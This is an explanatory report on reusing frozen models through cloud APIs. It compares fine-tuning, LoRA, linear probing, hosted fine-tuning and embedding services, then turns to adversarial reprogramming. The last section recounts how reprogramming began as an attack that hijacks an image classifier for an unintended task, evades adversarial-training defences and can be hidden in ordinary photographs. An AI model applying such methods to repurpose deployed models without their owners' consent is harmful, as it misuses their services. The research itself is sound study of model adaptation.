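# Transfer learning and the reuse of frozen models through cloud APIs

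## What a cloud model shows its users

Transfer learning reuses what a machine-learning model learned on one task to perform another. It matters most where labelled examples are scarce, as in medicine, because a model trained on millions of photographs may need far fewer new examples than one that starts from nothing. The usual methods change the model, so they require a copy of it, but many of the most capable models run only on their owners' computers. Customers use an application programming interface (API) to send inputs to such a model over the internet and receive its outputs. How they can reuse the model for other tasks depends on what the API returns.

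### How a classifier learns

An image classifier with 1,000 object labels receives each image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A colour image 299 pixels on a side has 268,203 of them. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer combines them using stored numbers called parameters, or weights. ResNet 50, a common classifier, has about 25 million parameters. The last layer produces a score vector of 1,000 non-negative numbers, one per label, that sum to one. A photograph of a goldfish might get 0.8 for "goldfish" and 0.1 for "tench", with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other 998 labels.

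Training sets the model's parameters by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the score of the correct label. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each the rate at which L changes with one parameter. Training moves each parameter w against its slope, w ← w − α·∂L/∂w, where α is a small step size, and repeats this over many batches of labelled images.

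Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. At each layer it uses that layer's parameters and the intermediate values the image produced there, so someone who has neither cannot run it. Taking the pass one step further gives slopes for the pixels, which show how the loss would change if, for example, one pixel became slightly redder. These slopes are useful to anyone who wants to change the image and leave the parameters fixed.

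The source task is the one a developer trained the model to perform, here naming objects. The target task is the new one that someone wants the model to perform. A model is frozen if its parameters don't change while someone reuses it.

Suppose a person has about 1,000 labelled medical images and an account with an object-recognition API. *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) used 1,034 samples, 503 from people with autism and 531 from people without. Each sample is a 200 × 200 image, computed from functional MRI scans, that shows how activity in different brain regions correlates. The source models classified 1,000 everyday objects, with labels such as goldfish and hammerhead but none for autism.

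The person could ignore the API and train a classifier from scratch, but 1,034 examples are very few for training millions of parameters. A ResNet 50 that Tsai and colleagues trained this way reached 51.55% accuracy on samples held back for testing. Always answering "no autism" would score about 51.4% on the full data set. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on the new data, reached only 52.88% in their experiment, so having a copy of the model doesn't guarantee success with this little data.

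### Levels of access

What the person can attempt depends on how much of the model's calculation is visible. From most to least:

1. Weights. The user holds the parameters and can compute everything further down this list. The user can also change the model, for instance by replacing the 1,000-label last layer with a two-label one and training on the scans.
2. Gradients. The parameters stay hidden, but the user receives the slopes of the loss with respect to the input. That is enough to train a pattern to add to every image. In practice gradients nearly always come with a local copy of the weights, and Tsai and colleagues call methods that need either one "white-box".
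3. Internal features, also called embeddings. These are intermediate values, typically from the layer just before the labels. ResNet 50 produces 2,048 of them per image. After one query per scan (a query is one input sent and the output returned for it), the user can train a small classifier at home with 2,049 parameters: one weight per feature and a constant.
4. The full score vector. Once the user has decided which object labels are to stand for which diagnosis, the loss on every labelled scan is a matter of arithmetic. The gradient is out of reach but the user can estimate it: change the input slightly, query again, and divide the change in the loss by the size of the change. Optimisation on such estimates goes by the name of zeroth-order optimisation. Altering 268,203 input numbers one at a time would take 268,203 extra queries per image, so practical methods alter them together in random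 directions.
5. The top few scores. The same arithmetic works only for labels that make the list. If the top five scores add up to 0.97, the other 995 labels share 0.03 between them, which bounds each missing score but supplies no slope. A label that stands for "autism" can also drop off the list between one query and the next.
6. A single label. The user can count right and wrong answers. Small changes to the input mostly leave the label as it was, so the estimated slope is zero until the input crosses a boundary between two labels. Methods that search for such boundaries exist, and they tend to need many queries.
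7. Text only. The user can compare answers and count them. If the service samples its answers at random, repeated queries recover a rough probability: 100 repeats of a question that draws "yes" half the time give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points, at 100 times the price.

Levels 4 to 7 are all black-box access, in which the user sends inputs and reads outputs but sees no parameters, gradients or internal features.

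The list is ordered by how much users can see, but a model lower on the list can be more useful. A model that returns only text usually accepts written instructions, which a classifier that returns 1,000 scores does not. Someone with a new task may well get further with instructions than with scores.

Access to a cloud model also includes what users can send to it. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods of adapting models behind an API by what each must send and read. Five need access to the model's internals. Some of these read features, and some insert their own embeddings partway into the model, whereas an ordinary customer can submit only a picture or a sentence. The other four send ordinary inputs and read predictions.

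Zhang and colleagues design their own method for what they describe as the strictest case, a service that returns probabilities but not embeddings or logits (the raw scores before rescaling). Tsai and colleagues likewise assume that the service returns a confidence score for each of the model's labels. Both assume level 4 access, but many commercial services return less.

### What image services return

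Rekognition is the image-analysis service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *DetectLabels*, the AWS reference page for the service's labelling function, a caller sends a JPEG or PNG file and receives the names of detected objects, scenes and concepts, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The response also gives each label's place in a hierarchy (a car is a vehicle, and a vehicle is transportation) and the location of common objects in the picture. It does not include the model's internal features or gradients.

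By default, Rekognition drops every label below 55% confidence. A brain-correlation chart resembles no everyday object, so it might get few labels or none, and the loss cannot include missing scores. The caller can lower the cut-off to 0 and request up to 1,000 labels, which brings the output close to a full score vector. But the scores do not form a single probability distribution. In AWS's example, a picture of a tulip gets the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a score of 99.06. A method that expects scores summing to one would have to rescale them first.

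Google's Cloud Vision service is similar and falls at level 5. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* documentation lists two values for each label: a score between 0 and 1, and a "topicality" value for how relevant the label is to the image as a whole. The service returns ten results by default, according to Google Cloud's guide to label detection.

The same service has a safe-search function with much coarser output. It rates how likely an image is to contain adult, spoof, medical, violent or racy content, using five bands from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The medical rating covers only whether the picture is a medical image, so it could not distinguish scans by diagnosis. A slight change to the pixels will seldom move a rating from "possible" to "likely", so a user who estimates gradients from these ratings will mostly measure zero.

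Google Cloud says it uses the bands to keep results "highly stable" when it upgrades the underlying model. AWS returns the version number of the labelling model with each response. A hosted model is frozen in that customers cannot change it, but the provider can replace it at any time. Anything a customer has tuned to the old version's scores may then stop working.

Smaller vendors have offered narrower models. In 2020 Tsai and colleagues used two Clarifai services, one that sorted images into five classes (gore, drugs, explicit nudity, suggestive nudity and safe) and one that only labeled them safe for work or not. Users saw the predictions but had no information about the model or its training data. With so few labels, even a complete score vector gives users little information. Two scores that sum to one, for example, provide only one independent number per query.

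### What language-model services return

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. These probabilities correspond to a classifier's score vector, and some services show customers a few of them.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's two main text interfaces, lists an option that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The limit was five in an earlier OpenAI tutorial, *Using logprobs* (2023). A customer can use this option to ask a yes-or-no question and see how probable "yes" was. For example, a log probability of −0.105 means 90%. Another setting adds a bias to chosen tokens, which can be strong enough to ban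 a token or force it. A model with these options is at level 5.

Support for log probabilities varies by model, and many newer models don't provide them. OpenAI warns that support differs particularly for reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers moving to the GPT-6 family must remove the request for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they never return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Astra's lack of log probabilities among the changes developers should plan for, in its entry for 3 September, the day Astra was released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies that the model accepts text and images and returns text, which puts it at level 7.

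The restriction predates GPT-6. In 2025, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, already listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, then o1, o3 and their relatives. The documentation for LangChain, an independent software library, describes a setting for Google's chat models that returns log probabilities for 1 to 20 candidate tokens at each step. Some commercial language models therefore still provide token probabilities, but a method that needs them won't work with some of OpenAI's strongest models.

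OpenAI released its Decisions API, an interface for classification-like work, in beta in October 2026 and made it generally available later that month. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna and turns text and images into what the company calls "typed answers", for up to 400 questions per request. Sorting inputs into categories the customer chooses is thus becoming a separate product that doesn't require the customer to repurpose anything.

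### Three premises

A common argument about cloud models rests on three premises:

1. Transfer learning needs a model's parameters or its internal signals, meaning gradients or features.
2. An ordinary inference API gives its users neither.
3. Some methods of reuse need only outputs.

If the first two are true, the person with the scans cannot do transfer learning on the object-recognition model. If the third is also true, that person may still be able to get a diagnosis from it by altering the inputs or reinterpreting the outputs.

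Whether the first premise is true depends partly on how "transfer learning" is defined. Tsai and colleagues write that fine-tuning "requires complete knowledge and full control of the pretrained model", yet they call their own method, which uses only the model's outputs, "black-box transfer learning". The first premise is false under their usage. From here on, this report uses the term more narrowly, to mean training some or all of a model's parameters, or training a new layer on its internal features. This makes the premise true by definition. The choice of definition matters little as long as nobody concludes from "the customer cannot do transfer learning" that "the customer cannot reuse the model".

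The second premise depends on the word "ordinary". The documented outputs of Rekognition, Cloud Vision and OpenAI's text interfaces support the premise. But providers also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which they train a model on the customer's data and keep the weights, and embedding services, which return features. Microsoft's Custom Vision, as Tsai and colleagues described it in 2020, let customers upload labelled images and trained a model for them that they could query but not inspect. Tsai and colleagues used it to train a traffic-sign classifier, which they then repurposed for the autism data. This was a fair demonstration that such a model can be repurposed, though a customer who already had labelled scans could have uploaded those instead.

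Only experiments can determine how useful the third premise is in practice. A method that works on a research classifier with 1,000 visible scores may fail on a service that shows ten labels or a sentence of text, or may need too many queries to be worthwhile. The model's age may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was so insensitive to small input changes that methods relying on those changes brought little or no improvement.

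## Transfer learning changes the model's parameters

Anyone who has a model's weights can adapt it to a new task in several ways. Full fine-tuning retrains every parameter, linear probing trains only a new last layer, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trained correction to the existing layers. All three need gradients of some kind, which an ordinary inference API doesn't return. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, though OpenAI is withdrawing its own.

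### One gradient step by hand

Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each, w and v. The first layer multiplies the input x by w to give an internal feature, h = wx. The second multiplies that feature by v to give the output, y = vh. If w = 0.5 and v = 2, the input x = 3 gives a feature of 1.5 and an output of 3. If the correct answer on the new task is 4, the loss L = (y − 4)²/2 is 0.5.

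By the chain rule, each parameter's slope is a product of two factors. One is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, y − 4 = −1. The other is the slope of the output with respect to the parameter, which is h = 1.5 for v and vx = 6 for w. The two slopes of the loss are therefore −1.5 and −6. With a step size of 0.02, the update is:

v ← 2 − 0.02 × (−1.5) = 2.03

w ← 0.5 − 0.02 × (−6) = 0.62

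The model now returns 2.03 × 0.62 × 3 = 3.78, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.025.

An API customer who sends 3 and gets 3 back can work out the −1, because it depends only on the output and the correct answer. The customer can't work out the slope of the output with respect to w or v, because the response shows only that v times w equals 1. If w and v were both 1, the output would be the same, but both slopes of the loss would be −3. More queries don't help, since every pair of parameters with a product of 1 gives identical outputs. Even a customer who learned the slopes would still have to store the new values, 2.03 and 0.62, in a model on someone else's computer.

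If the service also returns h, the customer can keep a private copy of the second layer, start it at v = 2, and take the step to 2.03 without changing w. The output moves only to 3.045, which is less progress than updating both parameters would make, but the customer needs only one feature from inside the model.

### Three ways to train

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained parameters, Φ, and applies the same step to all of them: Φ ← Φ − α·∂L/∂Φ. If the new task has different labels, the trainer also replaces the last layer. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025) adapted the image classifier VMamba-B to DTD, a small collection of texture photographs with 47 labels. For full fine-tuning, they trained 87,601,967 parameters.

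Linear probing replaces the model's last layer with a new one and trains only that layer. If z is the list of features for an image, the new layer computes Wz plus a constant for each label and rescales the results into probabilities p. With the loss −ln p for the correct label, the update is W ← W − α(p − t)zᵀ, where α is the learning rate and t is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The update uses only z from the original model, so the trainer can compute each image's features once, save them, and train without running the model again. Linear probing on VMamba-B trained 48,175 parameters, which matches 47 labels times 1,024 features, plus 47 constants.

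LoRA falls between these two in the number of parameters it trains. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r, called the rank, is small. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 2, training adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of 1,048,576. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. Each step then updates A ← A − α·∂L/∂A and B ← B − α·∂L/∂B.

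Those slopes come from backpropagation through the layers above, so LoRA needs gradients through the model, as full fine-tuning does. The model's behaviour changes as if someone had overwritten W₀, although papers on LoRA describe W₀ as frozen. Hu and colleagues point out that the trainer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

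| Method | What training updates | Trained parameters on VMamba-B | Peak GPU memory | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every parameter | 87,601,967 | 72.3 GB | read, differentiate through and overwrite all weights |
| LoRA, rank 2 | A and B | 740,911 | 67.5 GB | read and differentiate through the weights, and add BA to them |
| Linear probing | the new last layer | 48,175 | 11.2 GB | read the internal features |

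LoRA saves little memory here because backpropagation must still store intermediate values from throughout the model. Hergenröther and Orvieto also suspect their LoRA code was less optimised for VMamba than for transformers, the more common design. Savings can be much larger on a bigger model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

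Other options in this range include BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer. According to *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), these make up under 0.1% of the parameters in the models BitFit's inventors used. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) uses "transfer learning" for the whole range, from training only the last layer to fine-tuning all the parameters.

### LoRA usually comes close to full fine-tuning

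Hu and colleagues reported early on that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa large, a language model with 355 million parameters, LoRA trained 0.8 million parameters and averaged 89.0 over eight language tasks, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. They took the full fine-tuning figure from earlier publications, so the two results did not come from one controlled experiment.

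Newer comparisons are better controlled. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from business customers, with 5,000 examples per run. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, trying a range of step sizes for each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. The study measured loss on held-out text, and a slightly lower loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

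The step size, or learning rate, can determine which training method appears to perform better. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter language model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They compared LoRA, which trained 8.1 million parameters, with full fine-tuning, which trained 396 million. They used 29,095 examples and ran each method 15 times with different random seeds. At learning rates taken from earlier work, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts was 84.6% for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LoRA.

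They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data and reran the 15 repeats with the best rate for each. Full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, which counts as equal under the margin they had set in advance. The learning rate in the first test had been too high for LoRA. They ran this search only on an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't write it. On a matching text-generating model, full fine-tuning led by about 2.7 points at the original rates, and better tuning might have closed that gap too.

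The best ratio of LoRA's learning rate to that of full fine-tuning seems to vary. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, written for users of the company's hosted training service, Tinker, recommends a ratio of about ten. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate is therefore likely to be unfair to one of them.

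Alderete and colleagues cite work by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning when Llama 2 was trained on code and mathematics. Two models with similar scores can also differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. According to Alderete and colleagues, the new directions that LoRA adds to the weights cause the model to forget some of what it had learned, which a test on the new task alone would not reveal.

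### Small datasets

Training fewer parameters can help when there are few labelled examples, because a model with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise a small dataset. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. Hergenröther and Orvieto found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning on the DTD photographs in five of six image models. A standard vision transformer reached 77.0% with LoRA, 75.3% with full fine-tuning and 71.4% with linear probing. In those five models, LoRA won at every rank they tried from 1 to 16, so a lucky choice of rank doesn't explain the result.

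Random variation might explain some of it, though. Each score is a single figure, and a change of seed can produce a lead of one or two points. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), single runs had suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only on larger models, but that pattern disappeared with three seeds per setting. For a model with 300 million parameters, full fine-tuning scored 0.698 and LoRA 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty of 0.060 on the difference. LoRA trained only 0.26% of the model.

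It is unclear how small a dataset must be for LoRA to outperform full fine-tuning, and *Medical Image Segmentation* calls the medical literature's disagreement on this point unresolved. The paper describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues on classifying skin images, in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning when they used about 80% of the data or less, while BitFit did so only below 20%. No study has yet varied the amount of data within one field while also comparing fields at equal amounts of data.

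For linear probing the results differ much more from task to task. It did very well on IDRiD, a small set of retinal photographs.

A simple classifier on the frozen features of RETFound, a model for retinal images, had an AUROC of 93.3 out of 100, while partly fine-tuning the same model gave 86.9. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which compiles this and similar results, warns against treating this one as a general argument for freezing models.

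On three-dimensional scans, by contrast, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested two medical models, MedicalNet and VoCo. MedicalNet's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.654 with linear probing and 0.899 with full fine-tuning. VoCo's was 0.702 with linear probing and 0.919 with full fine-tuning. LoRA's scores fell in between.

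A probe can use only the information that the features retain, and a model trained for other purposes may have discarded what the new task needs. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes this problem in chest X-rays. Its experiments included a ResNet 50 fine-tuned end to end to check that the signal was present in the pixels.

Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. The task was to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in images of tumours. They trained on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the available examples; 0.1% of the larger of their two datasets is only about 50 labelled cells. Across their seven models taken together, LoRA beat linear probing at every training set size. With all the data, a pathology model called Virchow2 reached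 an AUROC of 0.88 with LoRA and 0.85 with linear probing. With only 10% of the examples, LoRA came close to its full-data results.

The gap was much wider on tumour types absent from the training data, where the best LoRA model scored 0.88 and linear probes on the pathology models scored 0.61 to 0.66. Some of LoRA's advantage may have come from Ammeling and colleagues flipping, rotating and recolouring the training images for LoRA but not for the linear probes.

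*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite images, reports a similar result. When the training labels were cut to 30%, fine-tuned models kept more of their performance than linear probes did, and both kept more than a network trained from scratch.

The person with about 1,000 brain scans could sensibly try LoRA first on a model they can download, then linear probing, which takes little compute. Tsai and colleagues reported poor results from fine-tuning on such scans, but their work predates LoRA, so it doesn't show how well LoRA would do.

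### Two barriers for API customers

An ordinary inference API doesn't let customers change the model's parameters or differentiate through the model. These restrictions usually occur together, but they rule out different uses of the model.

If a service let customers change its weights but returned only predictions, they could still estimate the slope of the loss. In the two-parameter model, a customer could raise v from 2 to 2.01, query again, and find that the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4851. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in v gives −1.49, close to the true slope of −1.5. Fine-tuning without derivatives is therefore possible in principle, but doing this for each of VMamba-B's 87.6 million parameters would take 87.6 million extra evaluations per step, far too many to be practical.

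If a service returned the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input but accepted no changes to its weights, its customers could train a pattern to add to every input, but they could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning therefore depends above all on being able to change the weights, and a lack of derivatives mainly makes training less efficient.

Linear probing avoids both barriers if the service returns features. The layer being trained belongs to the customer, and its gradient stops at z.

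Whoever runs the training does need the full control that Tsai and colleagues describe, but that doesn't have to be the customer.

### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples with correct answers, and the provider computes the gradients and updates the weights or a LoRA-style addition to them. With the two-parameter model, the customer would upload the pair (3, 4), and after the update the model would return 3.78 for an input of 3.

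LoRA makes such a service cheaper to run by reducing storage. Hu and colleagues report that 100 separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with 100 LoRA additions would take up about 354 gigabytes. However, if the provider merges each addition into the weights for speed, it can't easily process different customers' requests in the same batch.

OpenAI has offered hosted fine-tuning on a self-serve basis but is closing it in stages. OpenAI gives this timetable:

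- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create training jobs.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will lose the ability to create them.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with the models fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes one of these on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week, although OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

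OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four, but customers cannot necessarily fine-tune a recommended replacement. In April 2026, a reply in the developer-forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said that OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning itself was not going away. OpenAI announced the withdrawal 15 days later. One customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 versions and o4-mini were left to fine-tune by then.

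Other providers continue to offer hosted fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This account is secondhand and doesn't establish that either company's newest models are included. Thinking Machines' Tinker is another hosted option. Customers who use hosted fine-tuning depend on the provider to keep both the service and the base model running.

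### Embedding services

An embedding service returns features, which are all that linear probing needs. After one query per brain scan, the customer could retrain a classifier on their own computer as often as they liked at no further charge.

How well this works depends on which model produced the features. On the larger dataset in Ammeling and colleagues' experiment, linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.71 with models trained on everyday images and 0.81 to 0.85 with pathology models. A general-purpose embedding service could be a poor starting point for medical images, even if it uses a large model. The provider may also sell embeddings from a different model than the one whose predictions the customer wanted to reuse.

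The customer's classifier works only with the embedding model whose outputs it was trained on. If the provider retires that model, the customer has to send every example again to a new model and retrain the classifier. In OpenAI's forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one user argued that embedding models should stay available for a long time, with a year's notice before shutdown.

### Open-weight models

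Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This removes both barriers, and hardware becomes the main constraint. On VMamba-B, linear probing used 11.2 gigabytes of GPU memory, about 15% of what full fine-tuning required. O'Neill and colleagues write that adapting an open model is now the dominant way language models reach production. They work for Baseten, whose customers supplied the datasets, so they may see more of this kind of work than is typical.

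*Infra-Bench CLS* found that a strong pretrained model with a small labelled dataset outperformed an untrained network with a large one. For many tasks, a customer who can't fine-tune a closed model may lose little by downloading an open one.

A fine-tuned model can do well on data that resembles its training set but fail elsewhere, and the person who fine-tuned it has to look for those failures. Before fine-tuning, the 400-million-parameter models in Alderete and colleagues' study did no better than chance at spotting unsafe prompts. Afterward they scored 78.0% to 84.6% on prompts like those they had trained on. A model about twenty times their size, given only written instructions and no fine-tuning, scored 76.8% to 78.9%. But the small models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the large one flagged only 2% to 3%.

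### The premise that survives

API users can pay a provider to adapt a model through gradient-based training, or train their own layer on features that a provider sells. But a customer who can only send inputs to a model and read its predictions cannot train the model's parameters or train a new layer on its internal features.

This will apply to every self-serve customer of OpenAI's language models after 6 January 2027. They can still change their inputs and estimate how those changes affect the loss.

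## Reprogramming changes the inputs and relabels the outputs

Reprogramming adapts a model to a new task by changing its inputs and reinterpreting its labels, without changing its weights. The user adds one learned pattern, the input program, to every example of the target task, and an output mapping translates the model's labels into labels for that task. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the method as an attack and called the pattern an adversarial program. Later papers that use the method for ordinary adaptation often call the pattern a visual prompt.

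### How to build an input program

The first experiments used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Suppose someone wants such a model to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images 28 pixels on a side. The method has five steps:

1. Place the digit in the centre of an otherwise empty image of the size the model expects, such as 299 × 299 pixels. Call the result X̃.
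2. Create an array W of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value in the large image, and a mask M that is 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else. The program is P = tanh(W ⊙ M), where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of the model's rescaled pixel values. Since tanh(0) = 0, the program leaves the digit alone and fills only the frame around it.
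3. Add the program to the image: X_adv = X̃ + P. Every digit gets the same P.
4. Fix the output mapping. The first ten ImageNet labels can stand for the ten digits, so that "tench" means 0, "goldfish" means 1, and so on up to "ostrich" for 9.
5. Adjust W to reduce the loss −ln p + λ‖W‖², where p is the score of the label that stands for the correct digit. The second term is the sum of the squares of W times a small constant λ, and it discourages overfitting.

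The mask removes the 2,352 colour values in the centre of a 299 × 299 image, which leaves 265,851 in the surrounding frame to train. Training changes the frame until pictures of a 1 get high scores for "goldfish" and pictures of a 0 for "tench".

Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the program easier to see, and the method also works without one. After training, the user stores P, adds it to each new image and looks up what the returned label stands for, while the model does nearly all the computation.

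### Why a linear classifier can't be reprogrammed this way

A linear classifier computes the score of each label as a weighted sum of its inputs. Write x̃ for the pixels of the target image and θ for the pixels of the program. The score is then

v_x̃ᵀx̃ + v_θᵀθ

where v_x̃ and v_θ are the model's weights for the two groups of pixels. The second term is the same for every image. A program can therefore make a label more or less common across the board, but it can't alter v_x̃, which determines how the image itself affects the score. The difference between two images' scores for a label is v_x̃ᵀ(x̃₁ − x̃₂) under every possible program. The output mapping doesn't help much either, because it can only choose among the weightings that the model already has.

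A neural network escapes this limit because its layers include nonlinear steps. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x + 4θ)

where x is an image value between 0 and 1 and θ is the program. With θ = 0, the output is x − 2x = −x, so brighter images give lower outputs. With θ = −0.5, the second term is max(0, 2x − 2), which is zero for every x in the range, and the output becomes x. The program has reversed the network's response to the image by switching off one of its units, and no weight has changed.

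### The original attack needs gradients

The chain rule gives the slope of −ln p with respect to the program's numbers as the product of three arrays:

∂L/∂X_adv ⊙ (1 − P²) ⊙ M

The user can compute the last two because P and M belong to the user. Computing the first, the slope with respect to the pixels, requires backpropagation through the whole model, so Elsayed and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the model's parameters.

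Reprogramming removes only one of the two barriers that API customers face. They no longer need to change the model's weights, but they still need to differentiate through the model to train a program. An ordinary inference API doesn't allow this, though later methods estimate the gradients from many queries.

Once trained, a program works through any interface that accepts the framed image and returns a label. Someone with a local copy of a hosted model could train the program on the copy and then use it on the hosted model. But they could usually fine-tune the copy instead, so white-box reprogramming is mainly useful when the deployed model has to stay unchanged, for example because many tasks share it.

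### Six ImageNet models, three new tasks

The simplest new task was counting. Elsayed and colleagues generated images 36 pixels on a side that contained one to ten white squares, each in one of 16 positions. "White shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. They also tried MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. For each model and task they trained a separate program, with these accuracies on test images:

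| Model | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% |

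Accuracy on the MNIST training images was within 0.6 points of these test scores, so the programs had not simply memorised their examples. CIFAR-10 scores were much lower, at 59% to 69%. That is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but Elsayed and colleagues note that a plain fully connected network, which has no special design for images, does about as well. They could not tell whether a frame of pixels is too limited for CIFAR-10 or whether training had failed to find a good frame.

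The last column shows a test of whether the models were reusing what they had learned about photographs. Shuffling the pixels destroys all the strokes and curves in a digit, yet accuracy hardly changed, and it rose in four of the six models. Similarity between the old and new images therefore can't explain the result. The test is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on shape, because a fixed shuffle changes only the position of each pixel, and a classifier that weighs each pixel separately would do equally well on both versions.

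Adversarial training, a common defence in which developers add deliberately misleading images to the training data, did not protect against reprogramming. An Inception V3 trained this way still reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST when reprogrammed. Such defences target small changes to an image, whereas a program can fill the whole frame with extreme values.

A program can also be small or faint. Elsayed and colleagues reduced its area, limited its strength to a small percentage of the pixel values, and hid both the program and a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph. Inception V3 could still classify digits with each change, though less accurately.

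### From images to text and DNA

The input program can also turn text into an image, rather than adding a frame to one. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used this method to make image classifiers classify text. Their program learns a square of coloured pixels for each word in the vocabulary and arranges the squares in word order, so that a film review, for example, becomes an image. A 384 × 384 pixel image holds 576 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Each answer is assigned ten ImageNet labels, and its score is the highest of theirs. Using the trained program therefore requires only the model's top label, but training it requires full access to the model, as in the original attack.

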